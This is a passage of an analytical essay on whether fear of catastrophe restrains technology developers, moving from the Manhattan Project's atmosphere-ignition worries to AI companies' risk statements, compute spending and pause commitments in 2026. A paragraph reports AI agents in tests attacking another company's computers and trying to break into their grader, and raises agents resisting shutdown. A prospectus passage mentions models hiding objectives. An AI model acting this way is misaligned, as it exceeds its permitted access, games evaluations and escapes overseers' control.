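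The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a similar argument. In 1939 he realized that uranium might produce an immensely powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, German scientists doubted that they could produce a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany never pursued one with much conviction.

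### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists also had to consider whether their bomb might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might make more fuse, until the atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, as did Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, but Nautilus dates it to July 1943.

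Bethe, who did the first check, told Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, 2015) that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. Emil Konopinski then made more detailed calculations at Los Alamos. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses were always larger. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. They called this "disquieting" (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*) but added that only bombs much more powerful than those under consideration could reach such temperatures.

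Accounts differ on how certain the scientists could be before the first test, in July 1945. Bethe later insisted that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not strictly rule it out. Later experiments proved Bethe right about the physics, showing that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed, but in 1945 the case for safety depended on an untested estimate.

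Compton's supposed limit on acceptable risk is more doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, but Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

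If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, the 5 percent risk that the developers in the example would accept is more than 16,000 times his limit. Yet with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even a three-in-a-million risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

The physicists handled their disagreement well. Teller shared his worry, others checked it, and the group agreed on an answer before anyone acted. They all had a strong personal reason to get it right, and they could settle the question largely by calculation, which AI developers can't yet do for their own technology.

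It is much less clear that the physicists were entitled to accept any risk on everyone's behalf. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that there is no evidence they ever raised the danger with American civilian leaders. In Germany, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, did discuss it with Hitler, who was "plainly not delighted" by it. This wasn't why the German project stalled, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote on such a decision should perhaps include everyone it would affect, not just those able to act. Wartime secrecy made that impossible, and the 1946 report remained classified until the 1970s.

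## What AI developers have said and done about risks to themselves

The Manhattan Project's physicists kept secret their fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have talked publicly about the end of the world in interviews, in essays and, in October 2026, in a document for prospective investors. Because they have kept building AI anyway, some observers conclude that they can't really believe what they say.

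### "You just don't build it"

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the self-preservation argument in June 2023. The BBC reported him as saying that computers would one day be more intelligent than people, but "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it." The investor Marc Andreessen used the same reasoning in reverse that month in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that some of the people warning about AI were building or funding it, and advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words." On this view, people who feared the technology would stop, so those who carry on aren't afraid.

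In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

LeCun's argument holds only if developers recognize the danger in time and stopping makes them safer. He trusts developers for much the same reason that Greenspan trusted lenders. Andreessen's inference has a gap because people may carry on either because they don't believe in the danger or because they believe in it but think that stopping on their own would save nobody, and their actions don't show which.

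An AI company can also be ruined in two ways. It can go bankrupt, which ruins only that company, or its technology can cause a catastrophe that kills its staff, shareholders and rivals. The argument's premises hold to different degrees in the two cases.

### What developers know about the danger

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic, in its share prospectus published on 26 October 2026, warns that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern.

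The prospectus also says that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage the work meant to detect it. It says the models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline as a result." The prospectus adds that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

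In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at between 10 and 25 percent, including through misuse by people and conflict between states. Nolan reports this range as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's figure for AI killing everyone is presumably lower.

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI do what its makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent within ten years (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026).

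The risk estimates from Anthropic support the knowledge premise much better than most of the older cases do. At Citigroup, the people who knew about the bad mortgages worked far below Prince, the chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior researcher gave similar estimates, and both did so before any disaster, so hindsight can't have influenced them.

Amodei's estimate is of the total risk from AI, which differs from the risk he thinks he is taking by building it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also thinks the total risk would be higher if Anthropic didn't exist. If he is right, someone who wants to survive should keep the company going even when the total risk is terrible. But his published range doesn't show whether he is right, and a developer can easily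 believe it is safer than others, which is hard to check.

### Is it marketing, or lawyers being careful?

Many people don't take the warnings at face value. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is very powerful. The British politician Darren Jones wrote that opinions ranged from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before companies sell shares. He said governments had to step in either way (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

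The warnings have commercial value, but they seem to be more than marketing. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. If the warnings were mainly marketing, however, we would expect them to be most prominent in the company's pitch to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, finds that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Marketing also doesn't explain why Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, or why a researcher would quit in protest.

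The legal explanation is stronger, at least for the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Most of the section concerns ordinary threats to the business. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the section contains little about the risks to everyone else. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. They have good reason to, because shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out but have little to complain about if it listed one that never arrived.

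The State of AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same law. It argues that talking about extinction in an interview has no consequences, but management is liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Both arguments seem right. The prospectus is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is, but strong evidence that they have considered one, so they could hardly plead ignorance afterward as Prince did.

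Many experts also put the danger far lower than Amodei does. In the data that Roussel and colleagues cite, roughly half or more of the researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome below 10 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put it at 0.38 percent. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so these forecasters had seen much less of the technology than Hubinger has.

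If the low estimates are correct, developers are taking less risk than they think, but that doesn't support the self-preservation argument, which is about how people respond to dangers they believe in. A developer who believes the risk is 10 percent and goes ahead counts against the argument even if the true risk is zero.

### How fear of bankruptcy limits spending

On 13 February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why Anthropic wasn't buying even more computing power. A data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, so he has to order it before he knows how much revenue there will be to pay for it. He said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and could in theory pass $1 trillion within a couple of years, but that if he ordered $1 trillion of computing for a single year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company (Ma, 2026,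 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

A larger mistake about growth would leave a much larger gap. Starting from $10 billion, two years of tenfold growth lead to $1 trillion.

| What happens to revenue | Revenue after two years | Shortfall on a $1 trillion order |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | None |
| Grows fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
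| Grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

So Amodei ordered less, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers. He accused some unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk. Defenders of the self-preservation argument would expect his decision, because he recognized the danger and could avoid it by ordering less.

By October, Anthropic had committed to spending at least $475 billion on cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic must pay much of this even if it doesn't need the computers, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company wrote in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

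Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The share sale in November brought in another $81.3 billion (Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026)). Together these would cover a little over a quarter of the $750 billion in payments. The rest equals about eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over several years and revenue is growing quickly, so the company may well be able to make them. But it has bet on growth, and its managers told investors so.

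OpenAI has taken a larger financial risk. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. He said that if OpenAI got this badly wrong, it should be allowed to fail, and other companies would continue serving customers. That fairly describes the financial failure of one company, but not a catastrophe, which would also harm people outside it.

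### Why budgets show more fear than schedules

A developer can lower its own risk of bankruptcy by buying fewer computers, whatever its rivals buy. If it trains its models more slowly, it removes only its own part of the danger from AI, and perhaps not even that if a rival takes its place. This difference alone could lead a frightened executive to limit spending while still moving quickly on research.

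The risk of bankruptcy is also easier to calculate than the risk of catastrophe. Amodei could estimate how large a shortfall would bankrupt the company, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and no calculation can yet narrow that range. Many people, including a company's lenders and suppliers, also have a reason to stop it from overspending.

Investors have much less reason to stop it from causing an extinction. Suppose someone with $100 to invest can buy shares that will be worth $112 in a year if all goes well, or a bond that will pay $104. The table shows what each is worth on average if there is a 10 percent chance of disaster.

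| Danger | Shares | Bond | Better investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company goes bankrupt | $100.80 | $104 | Bond |
| AI kills everyone | $100.80 | $93.60 | Shares |

An investor choosing between shares and a bond avoids the shares if the company may go bankrupt, because the bond would keep its value. Extinction would make both worthless, so the risk of it doesn't affect the choice. Tan's cancellation therefore applies to the stock market too. It helps explain how Anthropic could warn of the end of humanity and still sell 980 million shares at $83, which closed 17 percent higher on their first day. Staying out would not protect an investor either, because a single buyer's money barely changes the danger.

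Another explanation is that developers don't much want to slow down, because they expect AI to save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. For someone in his position, a delay could mean dying before a cure arrives, but that danger is small compared with the risks he describes. A healthy 45-year-old has roughly a 0.3 percent chance of dying in the next year. Even if advanced AI ended all other causes of death the day it arrived, a purely selfish 45-year-old should accept a year's delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

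Self-preservation should therefore make developers want everyone to slow down, but it gives them much less reason to slow down alone. Some may also fear catastrophe less than they say, and the contrast between budgets and schedules doesn't rule that out.

Reducing the risk of one kind of ruin can also increase the risk of the other. Suppose Anthropic's $750 billion falls due evenly over five years. It would then owe about $17 billion every six weeks, whether or not it was training a new model. During a delay, it could still use the computers for existing customers or safety research, so the money wouldn't all be wasted. But the larger the commitments, the more a long pause threatens the company with bankruptcy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in the prospectus that its business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A month earlier, Amodei had written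 that developers should pursue this "very carefully, if at all."

### Promises to stop, and the clauses that loosen them

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months because it was worried about misuse. Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude, its first chatbot, in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race between AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Both companies could clearly hold back a release when they wanted to, but Anthropic's decision delayed the race by a few months at most, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

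In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. On 24 February 2026, eleven days after the interview about bankruptcy in which Amodei explained a firm limit on the company's spending, a new version of the policy removed that commitment, which had been the company's firmest limit on training. The new version substituted goals that the company describes as ambitious but nonbinding (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material.

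The new condition makes some sense, because slowing down alone also helps only the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But when several companies are within a few months of each other, which one is leading is a matter of opinion. If each company believes another is ahead, no company's condition is ever met.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind doesn't go as far in its 2025 framework, but notes that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

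A clause like OpenAI's makes sense for a company that expects rivals to go ahead regardless, because one company's precautions may add little once the danger exists elsewhere. But rivals can also infer from the clause that careless behavior won't leave them far ahead for long, since OpenAI may partly relax its own precautions in response. And a developer that expects to give in when a rival goes ahead has little reason to spend years preparing to keep its precautions in place.

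Developers could also lose control of the AI itself. During tests in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He notes that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. A bank's loans can't resist when it tries to stop lending, but AI agents might resist being switched off, so a developer that waits for clear proof of danger may no longer be able to stop them.

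### What Anthropic has done alone

In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. The clearest concerned Mythos, a family of models that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had the models in February but released them to the public only in June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyberdefense could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

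In September Anthropic had also promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and they had started work by November. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this kind of access as a way to expose hidden progress, though access alone does not slow progress.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of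 advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer tiny. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and truly dangerous capability.

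| Wait after each model | Most it could add over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

Häggström has a point by Amodei's own standard. Amodei said in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The longer waits would provide about that much time, but the 14-day wait provides less than three months. Even these figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

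Still, these steps show that fear of catastrophe can affect a schedule. They are also quite easy to reverse, and Anthropic took them while it was ahead, when slowing down has the fewest drawbacks and does the most good.

### What developers would do if others joined

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't threaten to stop work. If they stopped together, they could probably slow their employers down a good deal, but they would lose their jobs, and rivals whose staff kept working would pull ahead.

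Amodei's September essay has the same structure. It proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, outside evaluators. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus a month later that Anthropic would not limit its pace unilaterally beyond accepting the evaluators. The delay announced in November went somewhat further, but Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to rely mostly on legislation.

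On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a metric. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

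Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures on that measure and offering to work together. However, he thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. If he is right, companies could stay within the limit while their models grew more dangerous. But two rivals had begun to argue about how to measure each other's progress, and any agreement would require such a measure.

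Antitrust law partly restrains AI developers from coordinating a slowdown. Rivals who agree to slow down may break the rules against collusion that protect customers from price-fixing, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. This makes it harder for developers to turn a promise to slow down if others do into an agreement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

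David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Karpf doesn't dispute that a race driven by money makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, had already argued that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively.

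Some of the proposals would favor large companies. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer about as much as a big one, so they burden the small one more. But the waiting period would favor companies that are catching up, because under Anthropic's version it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

The charge is therefore plausible for parts of the plan, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own training before any law existed. Before it published either essay, the company had also kept Mythos from the public for four months, which makes it harder to believe that the six-week delay is just an easy way to look sincere. Some rules can also help the company that proposes them and still make everyone safer.

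### How much restraint comes from outside

Outside pressure could explain part of what Anthropic has done, and in one case explains all of it.

| Restraint | Who decided | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude held back, 2022 | Anthropic | Little that is known |
| Mythos held back, February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Blame and lawsuits if criminals had used it |
| Export control on its models, June 2026 | US government | All of it |
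| Outside evaluators, from September 2026 | Anthropic | Public alarm, and a coming share sale |
| Pretraining delayed six weeks or more | Anthropic | Need to protect valuable models from theft |
| 60- to 90-day waits and limits on pace | Nobody yet | Would need a law or an agreement |

Anthropic opposed the export control and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, according to Fortune (2026). A company can want general rules and still object to an order aimed at itself. The episode suggests that a government can stop a developer much faster than the developer will stop itself because it is concerned about risks.

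Customers give AI developers reasons both to add safeguards and to limit them. Businesses that pay by usage bring in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and they have good reason to avoid a model that might leak their data or attack somebody. But they also want models that do what they ask. Amodei says rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to Anthropic's strict biology safeguards (Constantin).

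Investors mostly want speed. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended partly to investor pressure. That pressure is a weaker excuse for Anthropic than it was for Prince, whose shareholders might have replaced him. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). On the morning Amodei announced the delay, the shares were up about 8 percent. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that the six-week delay drove investors away.
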